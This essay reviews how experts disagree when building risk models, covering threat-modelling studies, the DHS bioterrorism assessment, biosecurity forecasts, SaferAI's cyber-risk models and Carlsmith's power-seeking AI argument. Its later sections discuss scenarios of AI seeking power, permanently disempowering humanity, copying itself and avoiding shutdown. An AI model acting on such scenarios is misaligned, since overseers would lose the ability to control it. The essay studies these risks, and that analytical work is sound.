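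The method also affected how the students described the problem. Some of their later requirements referred to "data stores", a type of box in STRIDE diagrams, when the information inside was what needed protection. Scandariato and colleagues treat these observations as preliminary because they had only four teams and little control over other influences. The observations still suggest that a shared checklist can make analysts agree more for two reasons. It reminds them of real threats, and it leads them to divide the system in the same way, whether or not that way is best.

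Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment that compared two methods. Opdahl and Sindre had each of 63 students use both attack trees and misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function of a system. The students may have found more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct. About a fifth of the threats in the newspaper study were wrong, so a longer list of threats is not necessarily better.

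Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 master's students analyse a home monitoring system. Some examined each element of the diagram, and the others examined each interaction between elements. The study replicated a 2018 experiment by Tuma and Scandariato, not the study of the newspaper system. The original experiment found a significant difference between the variants only in the share of threats that students found. The replication measured speed and correctness, and found neither a significant difference nor statistical equivalence, so it did not rule out a difference large enough to matter.

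The students who examined interactions did slightly better, although the STRIDE literature recommends that variant for experts. The difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence against the recommendation. Results like this can also change when an experiment is repeated. Mbaka and Tuma cite a comparison by Labunets and colleagues in which a visual risk assessment method helped students find more threats than a written one. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the two methods produced threats of equivalent quality.

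These comparisons test methods rather than people, so they give little evidence of how far two analysts would differ if they used the same method on the same diagram. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, planned an experiment closer to this question. Half of the students would each look for threats in the same diagram, using the same version of STRIDE. The other half would receive a finished list of threats and rank them by risk. This design would separate disagreement about which branches belong in the analysis from disagreement about their importance. They wanted to see whether gender, education and nationality affect the results, but the same design would suit a study of experts on AI risk.

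Tuma and Mbaka also planned to record the students' assumptions. They cite an earlier study by Van Landuyt and Joosen, who found that students using STRIDE made most of their assumptions to justify a threat or rule one out. In the newspaper study, one team assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which removed some denial-of-service threats from its list. Another team assumed that the system shared its storage with other systems, which added some threats of information disclosure. Both teams could defend their choices, but someone who saw only the finished lists would not know why they differed.

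### From students to experts

Much of the evidence comes from students, who are easier to recruit than professionals. Mbaka and Tuma reviewed 15 replications and related experiments in software engineering, including their own, and found that 73% used only academic participants. Whether the results also hold for experts varies by result.

People seem to neglect missing branches even on subjects they deal with at work. Mechanics did so with cars, and hospital doctors did so with diagnoses. Their knowledge probably made the effect smaller but did not remove it. An AI developer therefore can't assume that an experienced reviewer will make up for a gap in a tree.

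The figures from the STRIDE study are less certain to apply to professionals. Scandariato and colleagues cite other research in which students did about as well as professionals at choosing software requirements and estimating how long work would take. Their students also had more training in the method than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most. But experienced analysts know from past attacks where to look. Tuma and Mbaka report that experts cover the six categories of threat more evenly, while non-experts concentrate on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Experts would probably miss fewer threats than the students did, but the study included no professionals, so it can't show how many fewer.

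Some studies of practitioners report very good results. In one by Stevens and colleagues, cited by Mbaka and Tuma, 25 practitioners were highly accurate when they used a threat analysis method adapted from military planning. But high accuracy does not show that a list of threats is complete. The students' reports were also mostly accurate, and their main weakness was that they left threats out.

Expertise also helps most where experts have seen many cases. A mechanic with 15 years of experience has dealt with many cars that would not start, and quickly learns whether a diagnosis was right. Experts on severe AI harms have few cases to learn from, so they may be closer to the students than to the mechanics. Slovic and colleagues describe what can happen when specialists have to go beyond their data. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the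 clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

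## Expert surveys and risk models in biosecurity

Biological attacks are rare, but governments still have to decide which defences to pay for, so they ask experts for probabilities. In some studies, experts estimate the probability of each step of an attack, while in others they estimate the probability of the whole harm directly.

### A reactor method applied to terrorists

A 2004 presidential directive called on the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. Its 2006 assessment ranked 28 biological agents by how many deaths terrorists might cause with them. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Richard Denning of Battelle, the research contractor, called the method a direct extension of probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants. The method used event trees but no fault trees.

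The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008) describes an event tree with 17 stages. Each stage is either a choice by the attackers or a point at which the authorities might detect or stop them. Each has between 2 and 28 possible outcomes, which makes about a billion possible paths. DHS divided the tree into 28 trees, one for each biological agent, and many paths ended early because the attackers failed or the authorities caught them. One tree had only 1,184 scenarios, and the largest had 192,928.

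Each agent required at least 5,448 probabilities, many of them conditional on earlier steps. Groups of experts, most of them from Battelle, agreed on a value for each outcome, and DHS drew 500 random sets of probabilities around these values to represent the uncertainty. As with the agreed groups in DIGMAP, the consensus values do not show how far the experts differed beforehand.

### An attacker who adapts

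In 2008, the US National Research Council recommended that nobody base decisions on the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) bioterrorism risk assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. The main objection was that DHS treated attackers' choices as random events with fixed probabilities, as if they were pump failures. The reviewers wanted the model to calculate these probabilities from what the attackers want, what they can do and what they can see of the defences.

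In a made-up example, an attacker takes route X with probability 0.7 and route Y with probability 0.3, and the routes succeed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. The overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.37. A new defence then cuts the success rate of route X to 0.1. If the attacker's choices stay fixed, the overall chance falls to 0.16. If the attacker notices the defence and always takes route Y, it falls only to 0.30. The same problem arises in Schneier's safe example, where a thief who can no longer afford the bribe turns to threats.

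The reviewers also found the model needlessly complex. DHS had asked the experts for a range of possible probabilities at each branch, but only the average of the range affects the overall result. An expert who thinks a step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 could have answered 0.2. This shortcut works only if uncertainties about different steps are unrelated. If the same unknown fact determines whether two steps both have a probability of 0.1 or both have a probability of 0.3, and the two cases are equally likely, the average chance of completing both steps is (0.01 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.05, whereas multiplying the two averages gives 0.04.

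Some of the complexity also hid mistakes. In one case, DHS's formula for the expected number of attacks before the authorities intervened gave 1.25 when the correct answer was 10, and a proposed correction was also wrong, giving 91.

The reviewers' third objection was to the elicited numbers. To give a sensible probability for one choice, an expert would have to think through the attackers' whole decision, and the reviewers saw no evidence that anyone had done so. DHS also reported only each agent's share of the total risk, so a defence that cut the risk from every agent by two thirds would not have changed any published result. The results also would not have shown a disagreement between two experts whose rankings matched but whose totals differed a hundredfold.

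### The defence of the event tree

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that intelligence analysts had already considered the attackers' goals when they supplied their probabilities. One reviewer had accepted at a meeting that this was possible. This is a reasonable argument for using the probabilities under today's conditions, but they may no longer hold once defences change. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, two risk analysts who supported DHS's use of event trees, agreed that experts must reassess the probabilities whenever defences change.

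DHS also objected that the reviewers' alternatives assumed that attackers know which choices will do the most damage. It doubted that terrorists could know this, since the US government could not always predict an attack's consequences, even with sophisticated models. A realistic model would need estimates of what the attackers believe, and nobody had the data. In the example above, an attacker who never learns of the new defence keeps to the old mix of routes, so 0.16 is the right answer. The reviewers described their approach as conservative.

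As further support, DHS reported that a simpler method it had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is some evidence for the ranking but not for the probabilities behind it, and DHS carried out both analyses itself. DHS conceded one mathematical mistake but said this had not affected the results. It also complained that the reviewers had criticised a disease model planned for 2008. In 2006 it had used a model of that type for only 6 of the 28 agents.

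Ezell and von Winterfeldt asked seven specialists in risk and decision analysis whether event trees are useful for analysing terrorism. Five agreed that they are. The other two had reservations about relying on event trees exclusively and wanted to add other methods while keeping probabilities. The specialists did not necessarily know the DHS assessment, so the poll supports event trees in general more than the DHS's use of them.

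The two sides' disagreement was mostly structural, about how to represent the attacker, so better estimates for the existing branches would not have settled it.

### Fifty-nine experts and two rounds

Asking experts for the probability of the whole harm avoids arguments about how to divide it into pathways, but the experts still disagree. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) quotes an account of a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, in which security experts put the chance of a biological attack on the United States within ten years at 32.6% on average. For a nuclear attack the average was 29.2%, but 62% of the experts gave answers between 10% and 50%. According to the account, an estimate at the top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as one at the bottom.

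Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, published in *Science*, used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The 59 participants came from fields such as biology, public health, defence and counterterrorism. The researchers asked them how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years, who might carry one out, which broad classes of agent the attackers might use, and whether intelligence agencies would give a usable warning.

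*Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), a presentation to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, reports that experts still disagreed widely about the threat after two survey rounds. It does not compare the rounds, so it is unclear whether the second narrowed the range of answers. The chart of answers about an intelligence warning has a scale from 5% to 75%, and no more than 11 experts chose any single value. The panel did consider an attack by a state significantly less likely than one by terrorists or other non-state groups. It rated religious extremists as the most likely attackers, but not by a significant margin over other non-state groups.

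When asked whether there is a "red line" that defensive research on biological threats should not cross, 51 of the 59 experts in the survey said yes, but few of them defined it. The count alone makes them seem to agree much more than they did. Similarly, the teams in ASSURANCE all used the term "catastrophic rupture", but for different accidents.

*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* is a later Delphi study of biosecurity experts from German-speaking countries. Most participants did not substantially change their judgments after reading the others' justifications.

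### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again assuming AI had reached certain capabilities.

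| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

By these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

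The groups' medians are similar, but answers within each group differ widely. The institute's chart shows a confidence interval for each median, but these intervals narrow as a panel grows, even if its members disagree just as much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the institute's next survey, of 77 people, where the range of individual answers is clearer. The median for a similar outbreak was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. The middle half of the panel thus spans a factor of 200. In ASSURANCE, the highest and lowest teams typically differed by a factor of about 150.

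The first panel also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Once the condition was met, the conditional estimate of 1.5% should have become the new baseline, but the 77 forecasters the institute surveyed afterwards still gave a median of 0.3%. They were a different panel, so the comparison is rough. Their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised their answers if anything. The first panel may have given too much weight to the capability named in the question, just as people who saw a pruned fault tree gave too much weight to the visible branches. Or forecasters may have become less willing to treat a high test score as a sign of practical danger.

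### Testing whether AI helps novices

An experiment can measure one step directly. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using an AI system, and experts have long disagreed about how much uplift a beginner would get in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represented the stages of a longer procedure. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

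The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result does not show that AI was useless. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with anything from a slight reduction in success to a substantial increase, but it makes a tenfold effect on typical tasks very unlikely for those models and users.

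AI companies have released much stronger models since the trial ended in August 2025, and these could give more help. Users may also get better at asking for help. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and two fifths of the AI group never gave the models a picture of their work. But people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

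Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. The table gives the median predictions for completing the three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from both results, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. However, the virologists' medians imply that AI makes success 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's combined estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. The virologists' main error was underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner without AI.

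Forecasters expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did, and then overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. A model's test score and a novice's laboratory success are different steps, so a risk tree that used the score as a stand-in for success would have overestimated the risk from these AI models.

### Disagreeing about numbers and about bottlenecks

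Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after showing them the trial results and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the estimates covered a notably narrower range. Because the forecasters received the results and the predictions at the same time, this convergence may partly reflect the evidence and partly imitation.

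Their answers about imaginary future trials suggest how they thought the harm might happen. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If every route to an outbreak depended on a novice's laboratory skills, a fivefold increase in success should have raised the risk fivefold, to 1.5%. Suppose instead that only a share s of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success. If success becomes k times as likely, then

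Risk multiplier = 1 − s + k × s

With k = 5 and a multiplier of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, s is about a third. The forecasters put the risk at 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. That is a tenfold increase in the novices' success rate, and it implies that s is a little over a third. The rest of the risk could come from skilled attackers, states or laboratory accidents. The forecasters may also have doubted that success in a simplified trial would carry over to the real world.

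Experts can agree on the total risk but disagree about the bottleneck, the step that does most to prevent the harm. Suppose two experts each divide an attack into knowing what to do and having the practical skill to do it. The first gives these steps probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and the second gives 0.5 and 0.1, so both put the total risk at 0.05. If AI supplied all the missing knowledge, the first expert, who sees knowledge as the bottleneck, would put the risk at 0.5, while the second, who sees skill as the bottleneck, would put it at only 0.1. Because they accept the same tree, this is formally a parameter disagreement, but comparing their totals would not reveal it, as with trees B and C.

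Other disputes about the bottleneck are about which steps to include in the pathway. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson et al., 2014) describes a workshop where participants used the failures of past weapons programmes to argue that published information is not enough. Scientists also need tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and cannot easily write down. Some participants questioned whether this applies to synthetic biology, which is closer to engineering. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* makes the broader criticism that many assessments concentrate on narrow technical details and neglect the social and scientific conditions that affect what terrorists can do. An analyst who accepts this criticism would add steps that a purely technical tree leaves out.

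Asking experts to review a finished model does little to expose such differences. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimate assumes AI helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a complex virus, and also helps them plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. They had all read the same model first, so their agreement is weak evidence for the model's structure.

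The novice trial has a similar limit, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole procedure. Experts who think the main obstacle is one of the steps the trial left out, or that the danger comes mostly from trained scientists, could accept all its results and still have no reason to change their estimates.

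## AI risk models and the experts behind them

Researchers who quantify AI risk tend to divide the work as the bioterrorism model does. A small team lays out the steps, and outside experts then supply or check the probabilities. The most detailed example comes from two December 2025 papers by SaferAI, the research organisation behind the paper by Touzet and colleagues. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

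### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, of which they kept nine. They favoured attacks that have been common and dropped those where they expected AI to make little difference. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as AI worms aimed at self-driving cars.

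They then split each scenario into four factors:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team breaks down the chance of success in the most detail, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. The model includes only tactics that the attack would fail without, so an AND gate joins them, and each tactic's probability is conditional on success at the one before. If there are several ways to carry out a tactic and the attacker can try them all, an OR gate joins them. If trying one rules out the others, the team uses a "CHOICE" gate. For two independent ways that succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of success is 0.44 with an OR gate and at most 0.3 with a CHOICE gate.

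Murray and colleagues considered using full attack trees but decided against it because each tree would describe one particular network and need more numbers than experts could supply. They also explain why they split steps only up to a point. A narrow step is easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI system, but experts may imagine different mechanisms for it, and their combined estimates may then describe no attack that could really happen. A broad step avoids this by letting each expert count whatever routes come to mind, but the single probability it produces can hide a structural disagreement.

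The third task is to set a baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no real benefit from AI. The team bases it on incident reports, government and industry data, and case studies, and one specialist reviews each model. To test the reviewing, the team sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is good evidence that he would notice a wrong number. The team did not test whether he would also notice a missing step or route.

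Next, the team links the model to tests of AI systems. It uses Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks five from each set. Experts then estimate the value of each factor if a given task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI, and the models do not account for defenders improving their protection in response.

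Finally, a computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this many times. Each run uses one expert's answers throughout. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a probability of 0.1, and another gives each step 0.5. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Averaging the answers to each step first would give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and would hide that one expert is consistently more worried. The simulation therefore preserves disagreement about the numbers but not about the structure of the tree, which is the same in every run.

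### Nine experts and one ransomware model

The elicitation follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the questions and answers them alone. The experts then discuss one another's answers and reasons and revise their own answers in private, and the organisers combine the results. For every question, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Unlike participants in a traditional Delphi survey, they talk to one another, which in this study they did in an online workshop led by superforecasters.

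Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine models, in which a capable criminal group breaks into a small company, steals its data and locks its files for ransom. In each of two rounds, every expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and gave a range and a reason for each.

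The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because only probabilities are capped at 1. Estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Two experts' answers suggest that some of the spread was noise. One gave a value for a factor with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and the other gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

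Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they were far from the average as when they were close to it, much like the teams in the early Ispra exercise whose error ranges did not include one another's estimates. The main results don't give each expert's total for the ransomware model, so we can't calculate a ratio of highest to lowest like those from ASSURANCE.

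### Five experts made from one language model

For the other eight risk models, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the panel. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists, such as someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies, and asked it to answer as each of them. They used only one round because a second made little difference to the quality of the estimates. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

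The team also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware model, where they could compare it with the nine human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies three quantities together. If all three were 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about a thirty-seventh, of the human total. In some comparisons, the human experts expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated panel did.

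The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the people did. Murray and colleagues accept that the personas may be too similar. That seems the more likely explanation, since all five rely on the same training. Experts who studied together have the same problem to a lesser degree. If the language model's training didn't cover some way to extort a company, none of the personas' answers will include it. The spread among those answers measures how much they change with the description in the prompt, not how much specialists disagree.

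In an earlier test, the same team compared the language model's estimates with those of two groups of human experts, and the estimates closely followed one group's. This is a reasonable sign that the estimates were sensible, but it also shows another way disagreement can be hidden, because a panel that reproduces one side of a dispute will make the dispute look settled.

Narrow ranges can even change the direction of a result. The team calculates the average of a quantity as

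Average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Two of Murray and colleagues' models, on espionage and on ransomware against large companies, show less risk with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. They think this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way, and partly because the language model narrowed the baseline's ranges, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. For example, a baseline with a best guess of 10 and a range from 0 to 100 has an average of about 23. If the language model keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, and AI appears to have cut the risk by more than half.

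*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports more favourable results for simulated panels. On three cybersecurity benchmarks with known results, the panels' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.87 to 0.95, and they improved as the panels received more evidence. This shows that language models can tell harder tasks from easier ones. But the correlations would be just as high if every estimate were too low by the same factor, and benchmark scores are easier to predict than the number of criminals who will take up ransomware.

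### Who drew the steps

The structure was fixed before the nine experts gave their estimates. The SaferAI team had drawn up the list of scenarios with help from four cybersecurity experts and had chosen the tactics by its own rules. The panel could dispute a probability but could not add a branch, so the design limited it to disagreeing about parameters. Some disagreement about structure probably still affected the estimates, because an expert asked for the overall chance of "lateral movement", for example, has to imagine how many times the attacker moves through the network and by what means.

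Murray and colleagues warn that reviewers who receive a finished model may shift their views towards it. They suggest that several experts could build their own models and then look for consensus, but leave this for future work because of the cost. Reactor analysts have run benchmark exercises of this kind since the 1980s.

Analysts who use this type of model often add a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens in some way the model doesn't contain. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not covered every path. Adding just one route, theft of the AI model, tripled the total for tree A.

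In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the method, one reader guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building up to it in steps from benchmark scores. Jakub Krys, one of the modellers, agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation. He added that some experts had complained that the task they were shown had little to do with the step they were estimating. If so, part of the spread in their answers reflects different guesses about what the task was meant to show.

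*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), published a few months before the SaferAI papers, contains six flowcharts with no numbers. They cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control to AI, environmental damage and war. Each traces a single scenario, and Chin says other plausible scenarios are missing. The chart for gradual loss of control starts with generally capable AI, which displaces workers until people can no longer afford to live. The chart for war starts with a race between countries and does not depend on what any AI system can do.

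The SaferAI method would have trouble with both because it needs discrete steps that an expert can estimate. Its developers don't claim it works for slow, diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Requiring numbers therefore affects which pathways get into a model. Chin's charts avoid this problem, but they are one person's drawings, and they don't show which arrows other experts would dispute or how much each arrow matters.

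### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 specific AI risks but did not specify the pathways to harm. The study was a three-round Delphi survey, run between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of the risks they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that nobody takes further precautions against AI risks, and again assuming that practical, cost-effective precautions are taken.

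For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without further precautions. The table shows four of the highest. The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average and are much narrower than the range of individual answers. The fourth column gives an estimate of the standard deviation of the experts' answers, based on the width of each interval and the number of experts who said they knew the subject.

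| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the average | Estimated standard deviation between experts | Average with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points | 7% |

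The standard deviation is larger than the average in every row. Since answers can't be below zero, many experts must have given low figures and a minority very high ones. Saeri and colleagues likewise report that the panel largely agreed on the middle of the severity scale and disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. The scale gives a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and the global collapse of democracy the same severity rating, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms and causal pathways in mind. An expert thinking of cybercrime losses and another thinking of a pandemic could both answer 20% but disagree about how likely each event is. The percentages also can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, misuse of AI to make a biological weapon could fall under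 dangerous capabilities or weapons.

In their comments, the experts disagreed about whether some pathways exist at all. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, some expected that by 2030 AI systems could sustain complex attacks on infrastructure. Others thought that AI has no goals of its own, and that any harm would come from human values built into it. Discussing the probabilities in this branch of the model would not resolve the disagreement, because the second group doesn't think the branch exists.

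Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 finished all three rounds. It is hard to say whether the rounds brought the experts closer together, because the main results give no figures for how answers changed. The survey also pre-filled each person's earlier ratings, which made it easier to leave them unchanged. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate the change.

The survey's experts and the modellers also overlap somewhat. Murray and Chin are among the study's many authors, most of whom joined as panel members.

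### One argument and its reviewers

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is an earlier example of many people assigning probabilities to the same tree. Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

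| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a version that merely looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
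| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy also published reviews by philosophers and AI researchers, most of whom filled in their own numbers. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002%, or one in five million, while David Wallace arrived at 2% and Ben Levinstein at 12%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, arrived at 65%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the risk at 77% or more.

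The highest of these is nearly four million times the lowest, a far wider gap than in any of the reactor or chemical exercises. Much of the gap comes from multiplying six steps together, because an average difference of about twelvefold per step compounds into a factor of millions. A reviewer whose steps average about 8% (a geometric average, which suits multiplication) ends at one in five million, while one whose steps average about 96% ends at 77%.

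Because all the reviewers used the same six premises, their disagreement appears to be only about parameters. But Soares also objected to the structure. In an essay the following year, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he argued that disaster can come about in many separate ways, while a good outcome requires many things to go right. He would put survival at the end of the chain and disaster on the side branches. He based his 77% on premises someone else had chosen, so readers can infer little from it about the tree he would have drawn.

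### Whether long chains make risks look small

Soares's complaint is an instance of a more general objection, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump went on to win.

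Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps tends to give too low an estimate, because people don't adjust enough for the earlier steps having happened. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than anyone expected at the start, so he should be more likely to survive the sixth. Yudkowsky also thinks people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1, and that they overlook ways the outcome could happen without one of the steps. Someone who believes that each of six steps is 95% likely, given the earlier ones, should put the probability of all six at 74%. If they write down 85% for each step out of caution, they get 38%.

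The usual reply is that the arithmetic is correct and reviewers should give better answers. A reviewer who finds a premise nearly certain can say so, as Soares did. Splitting a story into steps can also correct overestimates, since people often find a detailed story more believable than they would if they considered how many things must be true for it to happen. Carlsmith acknowledged that a long list of premises might lower his estimate.

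Both sides are partly right, because the direction of the bias depends on whether the chain ends in survival or disaster. If survival requires six things to go right and a cautious expert gives each an 85% chance, multiplying them gives a 38% chance of survival and a 62% chance of disaster. If the expert is equally cautious about a six-step chain that ends in disaster, the chance of disaster comes out at 38%. Asking each expert to estimate both chains would reveal the bias, because the two estimates of disaster should match.

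The objection is the counterpart of the unpacking effect found in doctors. The estimated probability of a harm tends to rise when more alternative routes to it are listed and fall when more required steps are listed. The SaferAI models are exposed mainly to the second effect, because they join up to 14 tactics with AND gates and make no allowance for routes they leave out. Comparison with recorded attacks can correct the baseline, but no such record exists for the AI systems that the experts had to imagine.

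### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters stayed apart

Experts may also disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. All of the worried group were specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group moved much towards the other after weeks of discussion. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

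The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years but disagreed about the longer run, including how soon AI would surpass people and how well society would adapt. They also disagreed about how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs.

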